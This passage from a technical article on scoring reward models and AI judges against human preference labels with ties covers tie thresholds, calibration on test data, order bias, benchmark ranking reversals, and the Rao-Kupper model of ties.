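When 12% of pairs are human ties, a model can be most accurate by never predicting a tie, even if its score differences are three times as likely to fall near zero for ties as for other pairs (c = 3). The best threshold is then zero or close to it, even though the scores contain information about ties. When more than a third of pairs are ties, a positive threshold improves accuracy even if the scores contain no such information (c = 1), so a large threshold isn't evidence that the model can recognise ties.

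Deutsch and colleagues calibrated the same scores for English-Russian translations on two sets of pairs. Ties make up 22% of the pairs when all translations are compared with one another, and 44% when only translations of the same sentence are compared.

| Metric | Best threshold, 22% ties | Accuracy before and after | Best threshold, 44% ties | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.02 | 57.3 → 57.9 | 0.03 | 40.2 → 60.6 |
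| COMET-22 | 0.01 | 56.4 → 56.3 | 0.07 | 39.6 → 57.7 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.00 | 54.6 → 54.2 | 0.05 | 47.4 → 54.0 |
| MS-COMET-22 | 0.18 | 54.2 → 53.9 | 2.47 | 36.7 → 54.7 |

The thresholds are larger for the set with more ties, and calibration helps substantially only on that set. The sets also differ in which translations they compare, so the tie share may not be the only cause. Calibration shouldn't lower accuracy, since a threshold of zero is one of the options. The small drops probably come from computing the calibrated figures on a sample of pairs. The figure for a metric that always predicts a tie also shifts, from 22.5% to 23.0%, although no threshold can change its predictions.

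Human ties make up 12% of Jin and colleagues' benchmark, but calibrating the threshold for predicting ties adds almost no correct predictions. If we convert their percentages into counts, their scalar reward model ranks 2,420 items correctly when the human ties are removed. With the ties restored and the best threshold, it gets 2,428 of 3,725 items right. Five of the eight additional correct predictions come from questions about images, the task with the largest share of ties.

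### How calibration reordered the translation metrics

Calibration greatly changed the ranking of the 18 metrics on the English-German data, where most pairs are ties. The two GEMBA metrics below score each translation by prompting GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

| Metric | Accuracy before (rank) | Best threshold | Accuracy after (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 32.5% (11) | 0.04 | 60.5% (1) |
| UniTE | 42.5% (6) | 0.14 | 59.5% (2) |
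| COMET-22 | 32.5% (12) | 0.11 | 59.4% (3) |
| MaTESe | 58.2% (1) | 0 | 58.2% (4) |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 56.7% (3) | 4 | 57.3% (6) |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 50.9% (5) | 15 | 54.5% (15) |
| REUSE | 31.9% (13) | 0.47 | 53.4% (17) |
| Always a tie | 53.4% (4) | 0 | 53.4% (18) |

After calibration, all five metrics that already produced many ties fell in the ranking, including the constant metric. Of the other 13, nine rose and four fell, including REUSE. Before calibration, the ranking mostly reflected how often each metric gave two translations exactly the same score.

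The table needs the constant metric as a baseline because of results like REUSE's. REUSE's scores correlate slightly negatively with the human scores, so it ranks decisive pairs a little worse than a coin toss would. Calibration still raised its accuracy by more than 21 points, to 53.4%, by turning most of its verdicts into ties. Without the baseline, that figure might make REUSE look mediocre, when it is no better than a metric that ignores the translations. Metric-X's 60.5% is likewise best judged by its seven-point lead over the constant metric.

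### Fitting the threshold on the test set

Tie calibration chooses the threshold using the same human labels it then uses to measure accuracy. Normally that would be a serious fault, because anyone using the model on new data has no labels for choosing the threshold.

Deutsch and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer, using the metric BLEURT-20 and data from the 2021 and 2022 translation competitions. For English-German, the best thresholds for the two years differed by 0.03, and using one year's threshold on the other changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese-English, the thresholds didn't transfer. Only 23% of the 2021 pairs were ties, compared with 41% in 2022, and on the 2021 data there was almost never a reason to call a tie. They suspect that the difference in tie share is the reason the thresholds didn't transfer. The one-third condition supports this explanation,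 because to meet it, human ties have to be 1.7 times as concentrated near zero as other pairs in the 2021 data, but only 0.7 times in the 2022 data.

They accept that thresholds that carry over to new data would be desirable, but argue that fitting them on the test set still gives a fair comparison. Every metric gets its best threshold, so none loses points merely because it never gives two outputs the same score. They cite a precedent in speech translation, where researchers have evaluated systems using an ideal division of the speech into sentences. They say they know of no way to prove their method fairer, and rely on experiments and on the fact that it avoids the known faults of older measures.

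Their argument is convincing when all the models are scalar, because each gets only one fitted number, which can't overfit a large test by much. The overfitting is noticeable on small splits. Suppose 50 of the 229 image editing items in Jin and colleagues' benchmark have small score differences, and that calling them ties doesn't change accuracy on average. The human ties still won't be spread evenly among them, so some threshold will look better than zero by chance, typically by about four items, or nearly two points. None of that gain would carry over to new data. If the same proportion of VideoGen-RewardBench's 26,457 pairs were in this position, and the pairs were independent, the false gain would be only about 0.2 points.

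The argument is weaker when scalar models are compared with generative judges. Jin and colleagues give each scalar model the threshold that maximises its accuracy on the test, while the judges label ties without a tuned threshold. The advantage is small on their benchmark, where calibration improved their own model's result by eight verdicts. On the English-German data, calibration raised Metric-X's score by 28 points, so the same advantage could determine the ranking.

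A held-out threshold removes the false gain. The tester splits the prompts at random into two halves, keeping all pairs from the same prompt together. The tester chooses the threshold on one half and measures accuracy on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two accuracies. This takes only a little extra computation.

Held-out calibration doesn't solve the transfer problem, because both halves of the data have the same tie share. A developer who expects a different tie share in use can weight the labelled pairs before calibrating. To move from 23% to 41% ties, the developer would count each human tie as 0.41/0.23, or about 1.8 pairs, and each remaining pair as 0.59/0.77, or about 0.8. This works only if the tie share is the main thing that changes. If the new responses come from a better generator, the differences between them may also be smaller.

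Another choice is whether to fit one threshold for the whole test or one for each task. Doostmohammadi and colleagues used one threshold per metric for all 20 of their text tasks, because separate thresholds fail on tasks where people gave every answer the same score, making every pair a tie. A threshold fitted to such a task alone could be as wide as the metric's whole range, and any metric would then score 100%. However, they still fitted the shared threshold on the test data.

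### Threshold ties are not transitive

If three images score 2.3, 1.9 and 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Ties from a threshold therefore don't sort responses into groups of equals. This matters when ranking several responses or finding all the joint winners, but not in a benchmark made of separate pairs. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to the results of significance tests, where A may not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, although A differs significantly from C.

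Dividing the scale into fixed bands would make ties transitive. But if one band ended at 1.5, scores of 1.49 and 1.51 would fall into different bands and count as a clear preference, while 1.51 and 1.99 could count as a tie. Transitivity isn't necessarily a reason to prefer bands, since human ties may not be transitive either. A person can overlook each of two small differences and still notice their sum.

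### Offering a generative judge a tie

A generative judge can answer "tie" if its prompt allows it. Jin and colleagues use two prompts, both of which tell the judge to analyse the criterion and the responses before giving its verdict. One allows only A or B. The other adds a third answer for when the judge can't decide or the responses are equal, but also tells it to be "as decisive as possible" and to try to avoid ties.

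A judge would give the third answer, a tie, both when it clearly sees two equally good images and when it can't make out either image. The instruction to avoid ties works like a threshold of unknown size, and judges may follow it to different degrees.

The published accuracies suggest that two judges given the same wording produced very different numbers of ties. Across the seven tasks without audio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1,955 items right when human ties were excluded and it had to choose a winner, and 1,954 right when the ties were restored and it could answer "tie". We would expect this from a judge that hardly ever used the option. On text-to-audio pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 241 correct verdicts to 131. Restoring the ties only added items, so at least 110 of its correct verdicts must have changed, most likely to "tie", since the tie option was the main change to the prompt.

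Testers already calibrate thresholds for scalar models, and they could treat judges more similarly. They could try several prompt wordings on held-out pairs and keep the one whose verdicts best match people's. They could also have the judge rate the strength of its preference, for example from one to five, and find the best cut-off for a tie.

Hu and colleagues' scoring rule gives credit when a judge's tie matches a human tie, but their benchmark contains no human ties. Answering "tie" is therefore always wrong, while guessing a preference would be right half the time.

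### Judging each pair in both orders

Many judges tend to favour the response they see first. Jin and colleagues randomise the order of the responses and instruct the judge to ignore it. Random order keeps the bias from systematically helping one side, but the errors it causes still affect the score. Hu and colleagues run every pair in both orders, which also shows when a judge's verdict changes with the order.

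Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs with a human winner, each in both orders. It is right both times on 60 pairs, wrong both times on 15, and contradicts itself on 25. Its accuracy depends on how the tester treats the contradictions:

| Treatment of contradictory verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count both verdicts separately | 72.5% |
| Count the pair as an error | 60% |
| Leave the pair out | 80% |

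Hu and colleagues count the verdicts from the two orders separately, which gives a contradiction half credit. They say this penalises judges with a strong order bias. The penalty is milder than counting a contradiction as an error, and on average the judge gets the same score as it would from a single run in random order.

Counting both verdicts also doubles the number of data points, but the two verdicts on one pair aren't independent, so precision improves less than it would with twice as many independent verdicts. With the proportions above and 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 if each pair is run only once and 1.0 if the 2,000 verdicts are treated as independent.

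If the test includes human ties, the tester can also treat a contradiction as a tie, which is reasonable because the judge evidently has no firm preference. Suppose the test adds 20 pairs that people called ties, and the judge contradicts itself on 12 of them. Treating contradictions as ties gives 60 + 12 = 72 correct verdicts out of 120, while counting both verdicts separately gives 60 + 12.5 = 72.5. The tie rule does slightly worse because only 12 of the 37 contradictory pairs, or 32%, are human ties. The same one-third condition applies because a judge that contradicts itself is right exactly half the time on pairs with a winner.

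If contradictory verdicts count as ties, order bias acts like a tie threshold. Suppose a judge gives each response an internal score and adds 0.5 to whichever response comes first. If A is ahead by 0.3 without the bonus, the judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first. The same contradiction occurs whenever the difference is below 0.5, so the verdicts match those from a tie threshold of 0.5. But this threshold is set by the size of the bias and isn't chosen to match the human labels. Reducing the bias would also reduce the number of ties, and a judge with no bias would produce none, however well it could recognise equal responses. An explicit tie option therefore makes more sense than relying on contradictions.

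Real judges also vary from one run to the next, so some contradictions are random. Repeating each order several times would separate this noise from the bias, because only the noise averages out. Hu and colleagues tested how much repetition helps by taking a majority vote over up to nine judgements per pair. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 to 1.2 points for two GPT and two Gemini models, and not at all for the Qwen3-VL models. On 1,200 pairs, gains this small could be partly chance. Most of the judges' errors seem to be consistent across runs, so repeating the question won't remove them.

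Repeated judgements could still help identify ties. A judge is much less certain when it prefers A in five runs out of nine than when it prefers A in all nine, so a tester could calibrate a threshold on the size of the majority and call a tie below it.

### Scoring each response separately

A generative judge can also score each response without seeing the other. This removes the order problem and makes the judge work like a scalar reward model, but its scores are usually much coarser than a scalar model's, so many pairs tie even without a threshold.

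Doostmohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate written answers on the same 1-to-3 scale as their human raters. Its scores tied on 52% of pairs on average, almost as often as the human scores. When the prompt included a reference answer, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's on 81% of English pairs, counting ties. Without the reference, agreement fell to 62%, and GPT-4 rated answers too generously. On a short scale, a generous judge gives the top score to both a good answer and a flawed one, so it can produce a plausible number of ties but on the wrong pairs.

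GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also give translations only a few distinct scores. Deutsch and colleagues found that between 47% and 70% of pairs tied, depending on the model and the languages. Calibration can add ties by treating close scores as equal, as it did for GEMBA with GPT-3.5, but it can't recover which of two responses with the same score is better.

Jin and colleagues compared separate scoring with pairwise judging for six models and concluded that pairwise judging is significantly better. All six scored much higher with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 71.60% with pairwise judging and 53.30% with separate scoring. But they don't report the tie rate for separate scoring, so its lower results could reflect worse judgement, more ties, or both.

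With separate scores, Gemma 3 4B reaches only 37.61% accuracy and Qwen2.5-VL 7B only 43.62%. Tossing a coin would reach about 47%, if these figures, like the pairwise ones, average ties-excluded and ties-included accuracy over the seven tasks without audio. Both models do far better than a coin toss when judging pairs, so the most likely explanation for their low results with separate scores is that equal scores count as errors on pairs with a human winner.

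Suppose, then, that a judge ranks responses exactly as well with separate scores as it does with pairwise judging, except that a fraction q of its pairs tie. Suppose also that these ties are equally common among human ties and other pairs, and that the pairwise judge itself almost never answers "tie". Human ties make up 13.2% of an average task, and they affect only the ties-included half of the figure, so the expected score is

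$$S = (1-q)\,P + 6.6\,q$$

where P is the pairwise score in percent. Solving for q gives the tie rate that would explain each gap entirely:

| Judge | Pairwise | Separate | Tie rate that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.60 | 53.30 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.21 | 50.98 | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.58 | 50.05 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.36 | 49.52 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.58 | 43.62 | 33% |
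| Gemma 3 4B | 66.61 | 37.61 | 48% |

The estimates are probably a little low, because close pairs are the most likely to tie and the remaining pairs should be easier to rank. Even so, all six are at or below the tie rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the text studies. Ties could account for the whole gap, so the comparison doesn't show that judges rank responses less accurately when they see them one at a time.

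Testers could also combine the two methods by scoring every response separately and then comparing only the tied pairs directly, in both orders. If 30% of the pairs tied, a test of 1,000 pairs would need 600 direct judgements instead of 2,000, plus the separate scores. The direct comparison would still need a tie option, or the judge would have to pick a winner between responses that people consider equal.

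## How scores and rankings change when ties are included

Ties-included accuracy is nearly always lower than ties-excluded accuracy. On Omni-RewardBench, Jin and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 76.66% without the human ties and 66.54% with them, and they call the ties-included setting more challenging. A model that never answers "tie" gets every human tie wrong, so including ties lowers its score even if it judges all the other pairs the same way. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that close pairs confuse the model.

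### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Separating the two explanations requires knowing how many items people judged to be ties. The published accuracies imply that 441 of the 3,725 items are ties, or 11.8%, ranging from 3.6% in text-to-audio to 18.6% in questions about images. These counts are calculated from the accuracies rather than tallied from the dataset's labels, but 270 of the 273 published task scores fit them exactly. The ICLR 2026 version of Jin and colleagues' paper has the same number of pairs and the same headline scores.

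If p is the share of human ties in a task, a model that never answers "tie" will score

$$\text{ties-included accuracy} = (1-p) \times \text{ties-excluded accuracy}$$

The next table applies this to each task separately and averages the results, as Jin and colleagues do. Omni-RewardModel-BT is the scalar reward model they trained.

| Model | Tasks | Ties excluded | Ties included | Expected if it never answered "tie" |
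|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 76.66 | 66.54 | 66.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 75.27 | 65.12 | 65.31 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 9 | 73.68 | 65.36 | 65.20 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 73.13 | 64.62 | 64.57 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 7 | 68.23 | 55.16 | 59.19 |

For the first four models, human ties in the denominator account for almost the whole drop. Of the 30 models tested on exactly the seven tasks without audio, about half score within one point of the expected figure, and the rest score more than a point lower.

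The lower scores with ties included are weak evidence that the setting is harder, because random guessing also scores lower. On the seven tasks, coin tosses get 50% without ties and 43.4% with them. When ties are excluded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers 53% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. When ties are included, it covers the same share of the distance between guessing and the best score possible without ever answering "tie".

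Jin and colleagues are right in another sense, since a perfect score now requires a model to recognise ties, and including them adds very little to the models' correct answers. GPT-4o has the largest net gain on the seven tasks. It gets 1,942 items right without the ties and 1,979 with them, only 37 more, although the ties add 403 items. It may have recognised many more than 37 ties but picked the correct winner less often on the other items. The published scores don't separate the two.

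The comparison with the expected score is exact for a scalar reward model, because the scores stay the same and only the tie threshold changes. It is approximate for a generative judge, because changing the prompt may also affect which response it picks as the winner.

When ties are rare, a threshold can add little to a model's score. On five of the nine tasks, Omni-RewardModel-BT's calibrated score equals what it would get by never predicting a tie. On image editing, calibration lowers the number of correct verdicts from 136 to 135. A search that included a threshold of zero would have prevented this loss, so the search may have started at the smallest observed difference, which turns at least one pair into a tie.

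### Where the tie option costs the most

Averages over all the models hide a large difference between tasks. The next table uses Jin and colleagues' averages over the 35 models they didn't train, only six of which handle audio.

| Task | Human ties | Ties excluded | Expected without tie answers | Ties included | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 12.2% | 78.4 | 68.8 | 67.3 | −1.5 |
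| Questions about images | 18.6% | 68.6 | 55.8 | 55.5 | −0.3 |
| Questions about videos | 14.2% | 73.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | −0.3 |
| Questions about audio | 6.4% | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.7 | −2.4 |
| Text to image | 13.4% | 64.6 | 56.0 | 55.3 | −0.7 |
| Text to video | 11.9% | 66.6 | 58.7 | 55.6 | −3.1 |
| Text to audio | 3.6% | 52.6 | 50.7 | 34.8 | −15.9 |
| Text to 3D | 12.6% | 63.5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | −1.6 |
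| Image editing | 9.6% | 58.1 | 52.5 | 48.6 | −3.9 |

Scores fall most on text-to-audio, the task with the fewest ties. The average drops by almost 18 points, and only two of those come from adding tied items to the denominator. The other 16 come from judges answering "tie" when people preferred one of the clips. MiniCPM-o 2.6 falls from 54.8% to 21.9%. If it picked winners equally well in both settings, it must have answered "tie" on about 63% of the items.

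These judges' tie verdicts may have accurately reflected an inability to tell which answer was better, since they barely beat a coin toss on generated audio when ties are excluded. But guessing would have scored better, because a coin toss is right on about 48% of the items and a tie verdict on fewer than 4%. The low text-to-audio scores in the ties-included setting therefore reflect both poor judgement of sound and the use of tie verdicts. The average for text answers is 26 points above the text-to-audio average with ties excluded and 33 points above it with ties included. If no model had ever answered "tie", the gap would have shrunk to 18 points. Jin and colleagues' claim that models judge some kinds of material much worse than others is therefore safer when based on the ties-excluded scores.

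Part of the loss on image editing comes from InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, a scalar model that scores 56.04% without ties and 9.61% with them. The lower score is what a model would get by calling every pair a tie, since humans judged 22 of the 229 pairs to be ties. If the model's scores had ranked 56.04% of the untied pairs correctly, calibration would have led it to predict no ties, for a score of 50.7%. The most likely explanation is that the model gave both images the same score on every pair, and the evaluation code picked one by default when it had to name a winner. In that case the 56.04% measures nothing about the model. This result also lowers the model's seven-task average by almost six points.

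### Rankings that reverse

On the seven tasks both models were tested on, GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 67.76% to 66.54% when ties are included, but Claude leads by 76.66% to 76.28% when they are excluded. GPT-4o overtakes Claude because of 37 extra correct verdicts, with the largest gains on questions about videos (14 items), 3D objects (9) and text answers (8).

Claude leads by 13 verdicts out of 2,554 without ties, and GPT-4o leads by 25 out of 2,957 with ties. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the items, the standard errors of these leads would be about 16 and 17 verdicts. The uncertainty is larger than that because some items share a pair of responses. The reversal suggests that GPT-4o makes better use of the tie option on these tasks, but both leads are too small to establish which model is better in either setting.

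On the two audio tasks, the audio version of GPT-4o gets 41 fewer items right when it may answer "tie". This loss cancels the gain on the other tasks, so GPT-4o's nine-task average is close to that of a model that never answers "tie".

Differences in how models use ties can change their ranking even when the gap between them isn't small. On text-to-audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores highest among the six untrained models when ties are excluded, at 60.9%, but comes fifth when they are included, at 31.9%. Across seven tasks, InternVL2.5 38B beats UnifiedReward by 0.8 points without ties and loses by 4.2 points with them. InternVL2.5's score falls most on generated video, from 63.3% to 40.3%, although only 12% of those items are ties.

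Rankings can also change because the models' averages cover different tasks, regardless of how the models handle ties. In the published averages, Omni-RewardModel-BT rises from seventh without ties to third with them. Its average covers nine tasks, while most other models' averages cover seven, and the two extra tasks have few ties. The average tie share is 11.4% over the nine tasks and 13.2% over the seven, so including ties can lower a nine-task average by less. If every model's average covers the same seven tasks, Omni-RewardModel-BT moves only from seventh to sixth.

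### Videos judged one quality at a time

Human ties are much more common on VideoGen-RewardBench, for which Liu and colleagues collected separate labels for overall preference, visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. VideoReward is the scalar model they trained, and the others are earlier video reward models. Each cell gives accuracy with ties excluded, then with ties included.

| Model | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
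|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.30 → 41.86 | 49.86 → 47.42 | 49.64 → 59.07 | 50.40 → 37.25 |
| VideoScore | 50.22 → 41.80 | 47.72 → 47.41 | 51.09 → 59.05 | 50.34 → 37.24 |
| LiFT | 57.26 → 39.08 | 55.97 → 47.53 | 54.91 → 59.04 | 55.43 → 33.79 |
| VisionReward | 67.59 → 56.77 | 59.03 → 47.43 | 60.98 → 59.03 | 61.15 → 46.56 |
| VideoReward | 73.59 → 61.26 | 75.66 → 59.68 | 74.70 → 66.03 | 72.20 → 53.80 |

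For motion, random scoring and three of the four models all get between 59.03% and 59.07%. Models with different abilities would be unlikely to agree this closely unless calibration had made each of them predict a tie for almost every pair. So about 59% of the motion labels must be ties, and by the same reasoning, about 47% of the visual-quality labels.

The overall labels contain far fewer ties. Random scores and VideoScore both keep 83.2% of their ties-excluded accuracy when ties are included, as expected if 16.8% of the pairs are ties and neither ever predicts one. Pair counts from two other papers support this figure. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts 25,234 pairs in the benchmark, and *IsoVRBench* (Li and colleagues) counts 20,997 after discarding ties, which is 83.2% of 25,234. Liu and colleagues describe 26,457 pairs, but the smaller total also explains the random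 baseline of 41.86%, which is too high for 26,457 pairs with the same number of decisive ones. For text alignment, the ratio of ties-included to ties-excluded accuracy implies that about 26% of pairs are ties.

It makes sense for the overall labels to have fewer ties, because annotators who see no difference in motion may still prefer one video for its colours or its fit to the prompt.

VisionReward picks the video with better motion in 61% of decisive pairs, but its ties-included accuracy is no better than that of random numbers. At 61% accuracy, picking a winner instead of calling a tie raises the score only among pairs where fewer than about 38% are human ties. VisionReward's score differences evidently don't isolate enough such pairs, so the best threshold labels every pair a tie. The ties-included score fairly measures whether the model can tell ties from clear wins, but it doesn't reflect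 the model's real but modest ability to judge motion.

Which quality VideoReward judges best also depends on whether ties are included. With ties, it scores highest on motion, at 66.0%, well above visual quality at 59.7%. Without ties, it scores slightly higher on visual quality than on motion. Motion scores higher with ties because a tie is so often the right answer there. VideoReward beats random scores at their best threshold by 7 points on motion, 12 on visual quality and 17 on text alignment.

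On the overall labels, LiFT leads VideoScore by seven points when ties are excluded but trails it by almost three when they are included. LiFT often ties because it gives each video a whole-number score from 1 to 3 on each quality. Random tie-breaking helps it only when human ties are excluded. When they are included, LiFT's own ties remain, and a tie threshold can only add more. If LiFT ties equally often on human ties and on decisive pairs, its two overall accuracies imply that it ties on about 35% of pairs. The same calculation gives about 66% for text alignment. The overall rate is probably lower because the overall score is an average of three scores, so it can take more distinct values.

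On the older GenAI-Bench, where 32.8% of the pairs are ties, the top two models swap order when ties are included. VideoReward leads VisionReward by 72.89% to 72.41% without ties, a difference of six pairs, but trails it by 49.41% to 51.56% with ties, a difference of about 41. The order without ties is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues found the reverse when they ran both models on the decisive pairs, with VisionReward at 73.8% and VideoReward at 69.9%. Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score on this benchmark because the older videos differ so much from the model's training data, and a different choice of score may explain why the results differ.

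### Two ties-included figures that can't be compared

He and colleagues also publish scores on VideoGen-RewardBench with ties included. Liu and colleagues set the threshold for ties using tie calibration, but He and colleagues call a pair a tie if its two scores differ by no more than 5% of the model's score range, regardless of the labels.

| Model | Calibrated threshold (Liu and colleagues) | Fixed 5% rule (He and colleagues) |
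|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 61.26 | 59.69 |
| VisionReward | 56.77 | 54.31 |
| VideoScore | 41.80 | 16.79 (version 1.1) |

VideoScore's 16.79% matches, to two decimal places, the share of pairs that humans rated as ties (4,237 out of 25,234). The fixed rule apparently turned every pair into a tie, presumably because the model's scores fall within a narrow part of its range. Li and colleagues measured the same version at 57.4% on the decisive pairs, so it would have scored about 48% on all pairs if none had been counted as a predicted tie.

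The choice of rule also affects the paper's main comparison, which ranks models by their average over four benchmarks from outside the training data of VideoScore2, the model He and colleagues introduce. VideoScore2 averages 50.37, the best of the earlier models averages 46.05, and VideoScore 1.1 averages 38.87. Replacing VideoScore 1.1's 16.79 with 48 would raise its average to about 46.7, ahead of every other earlier model but still behind VideoScore2.

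One advantage of a fixed rule over calibration is that it doesn't use the test labels. But it treats models unequally, because 5% of the range is a wider margin for a model whose scores cluster together than for one whose scores spread out. A threshold calibrated on held-out data would avoid both problems.

The precision of the scores can also change accuracy. He et al. tested the same VideoScore2 model with whole-number scores and with decimal scores derived from the probabilities the model assigns to each number. On T2VQA-DB, a set of video pairs that they built from human ratings, accuracy with ties included was 30.22% with whole numbers and 50.60% with decimals. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the two formats differed by only 0.3 points.

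### When only the model can tie

IsoVRBench has no human-labeled ties. Li and colleagues made the worse video in each pair themselves, for instance by reordering segments, freezing frames or using a weaker generator, so only the reward model can produce a tie.

To check that people notice the changes, Li and colleagues showed raters 45 pairs of each of the eight kinds and allowed them to answer "tie". The raters agreed with the intended label on 347 of the 360 pairs. They also saw 64 pairs in which both clips were the same, and correctly called all of them ties. (Such pairs would be useless for testing a scalar reward model, which gives identical clips identical scores whether or not it can recognise a real tie.)

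Li and colleagues publish one table that counts a model's ties as errors and another that excludes them. The half-credit column in the table below is calculated from the first of these and the tie rates.

| Model | Tie rate | Ties count as wrong (rank) | Half credit | Decided-pair accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3 (1) | 73.3 | 73.6 (1) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7 (2) | 69.7 | 69.7 (5) |
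| UnifiedReward-Flex | 2% | 68.4 (3) | 69.4 | 69.8 (4) |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | 2% | 68.1 (4) | 69.1 | 69.5 (6) |
| VideoScore 1 | 7% | 66.2 (5) | 69.7 | 70.3 (3) |
| VideoScore 1.1 | 5% | 64.5 (6) | 67.0 | 67.5 (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0 (7) | 68.5 | 71.3 (2) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9 (8) | 61.4 | 64.8 (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5 (9) | 50.0 | 50.7 (9) |

When ties earn half credit, VisionReward rises from seventh to second and PickScore falls from second to fifth. PickScore's score doesn't change, but models that tie more often overtake it. Five models are then within 1.2 points of one another, so most of the difference between VisionReward and PickScore comes from how ties are counted.

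VisionReward ties far more often on reordered and frozen videos than on other pairs. Dividing its score in one table by its score in the other implies a tie rate of about 42% on reordered videos and 44% on frozen ones, but only 3% to 5% when the worse video comes from a shortened rendering process, an altered prompt or one of the weaker generators. VisionReward scores a video by adding up its answers to 64 yes-or-no questions, and two videos made of the same frames probably get the same answers to most of them. The ties therefore suggest that the model fails to detect a specific kind of difference, but decided-pair accuracy leaves out the tied pairs.

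VisionReward scores 27.7% on reordered videos when ties count as errors and 47.4%, which is close to chance, when ties are excluded. The lower score could be misread as a preference for the scrambled versions. Li and colleagues report that six of the nine reward models score at or below chance on these videos. Excluding ties reduces that number to four, as VideoScore2 rises from 38.2% to 54.0% and VideoScore 1 from 49.5% to 55.6%. The paper's broader conclusion holds under either rule, because even the best model scores only 61%, compared with 100% for people.

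Many of these ties occur because a model gives only a few distinct scores. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 distinct scores and almost never tied, while LiFT produced ten and gave one of them to 40% of the clips. Li and colleagues found the same effect with two general-purpose models prompted to rate each clip from 0 to 9. On small samples, Qwen3-VL-8B tied on about half of the pairs and GPT-4.1 on nearly a fifth. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B for two decimal places didn't help, because it used only nine different values. Averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, brought both models' tie rates below 1%.

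Human ties and model ties need different treatment. A human tie is a label that a model can match, and removing human ties excludes the same pairs for every model, so all models are still scored on the same test. On IsoVRBench, a model's tie can never be correct, and removing model ties means that each model is scored on a different set of pairs, which depends on its own outputs. "Accuracy without ties" can refer to either procedure. Liu and colleagues remove human ties and break LiFT's own ties by coin toss, while Li and colleagues remove both human and model ties when they compute decided-pair accuracy.

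### What a paper needs to report

A reader can interpret a score on a test with ties only if the paper gives enough detail to rule out the confusions above. Five pieces of information do most of the work:

- **The share of human ties in each split.** A ties-included accuracy of 59% on motion quality is what a model gets by calling everything a tie, but on the overall labels it would be 17 points better than guessing.
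- **How often each model predicts a tie, split by split.** An average of 21% for VisionReward hides rates from 3% to 44%.
- **The counting rule for a model's ties.** On IsoVRBench the rule alone moves one model by five places.
- **Where the tie threshold came from.** The paper should state whether the threshold was fitted to the test labels, fitted to other labels or fixed in advance, and whether one threshold served all splits. For generative judges, the equivalent is the exact wording of the tie option.
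- **Both accuracies, on the same splits for every model.** Together with the tie share, they let a reader calculate what the model would have scored without ever predicting a tie, and so whether its tie verdicts helped or hurt.

Publishing the five counts of concordant, discordant and tied pairs (C, D, T_h, T_m and T_hm) for every model and split would cover most of this list and let anyone apply whichever rule suits their purpose. For a model tested on all nine Omni-RewardBench tasks, that would take 45 numbers instead of the 18 accuracies that Jin and colleagues print.

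## Training reward models on ties

Tie thresholds work only when a reward model gives equally good responses similar scores. Developers can make that more likely by including ties in the training data.

### What ordinary training does with ties

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner and a loser in every pair, so developers usually leave ties out of the training data, and many also drop near-ties. For example, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses when they trained the model on preferences.

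Without tied pairs, nothing in the loss directly trains the model to give equally good responses similar scores. Suppose two pictures of a cat in a bicycle basket are equally good, but one has warmer light. If pictures with warm light often won in other training pairs, the model may score that picture two points higher, and the training data won't include the tie that could have corrected this.

### The Rao-Kupper formula

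In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. They reasoned that a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will express no preference. If d is the first response's score minus the second's, and k is a number of at least 1 that controls how common ties are, the three probabilities are

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + k\,e^{r_2}} = \sigma(d - \log k)$$

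$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2} + k\,e^{r_1}} = \sigma(-d - \log k)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(k^2-1)\,e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1} + k\,e^{r_2})(k\,e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})}$$

The probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to one. The judge perceives d plus some random error and calls a tie if that sum lies between −log k and log k. With k = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

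The two video studies below that use this formula set k to 5, which gives these probabilities:

| Score difference | First wins | Tie | Second wins | First wins, ordinary Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 57.9% | 6.9% | 73.1% |
| 1.53 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 4.2% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 18.9% | 1.0% | 95.3% |

At equal scores the probability of a tie is (k − 1)/(k + 1), or 2/3. A tie remains the likeliest verdict until the probability of a win catches up with it, which happens when

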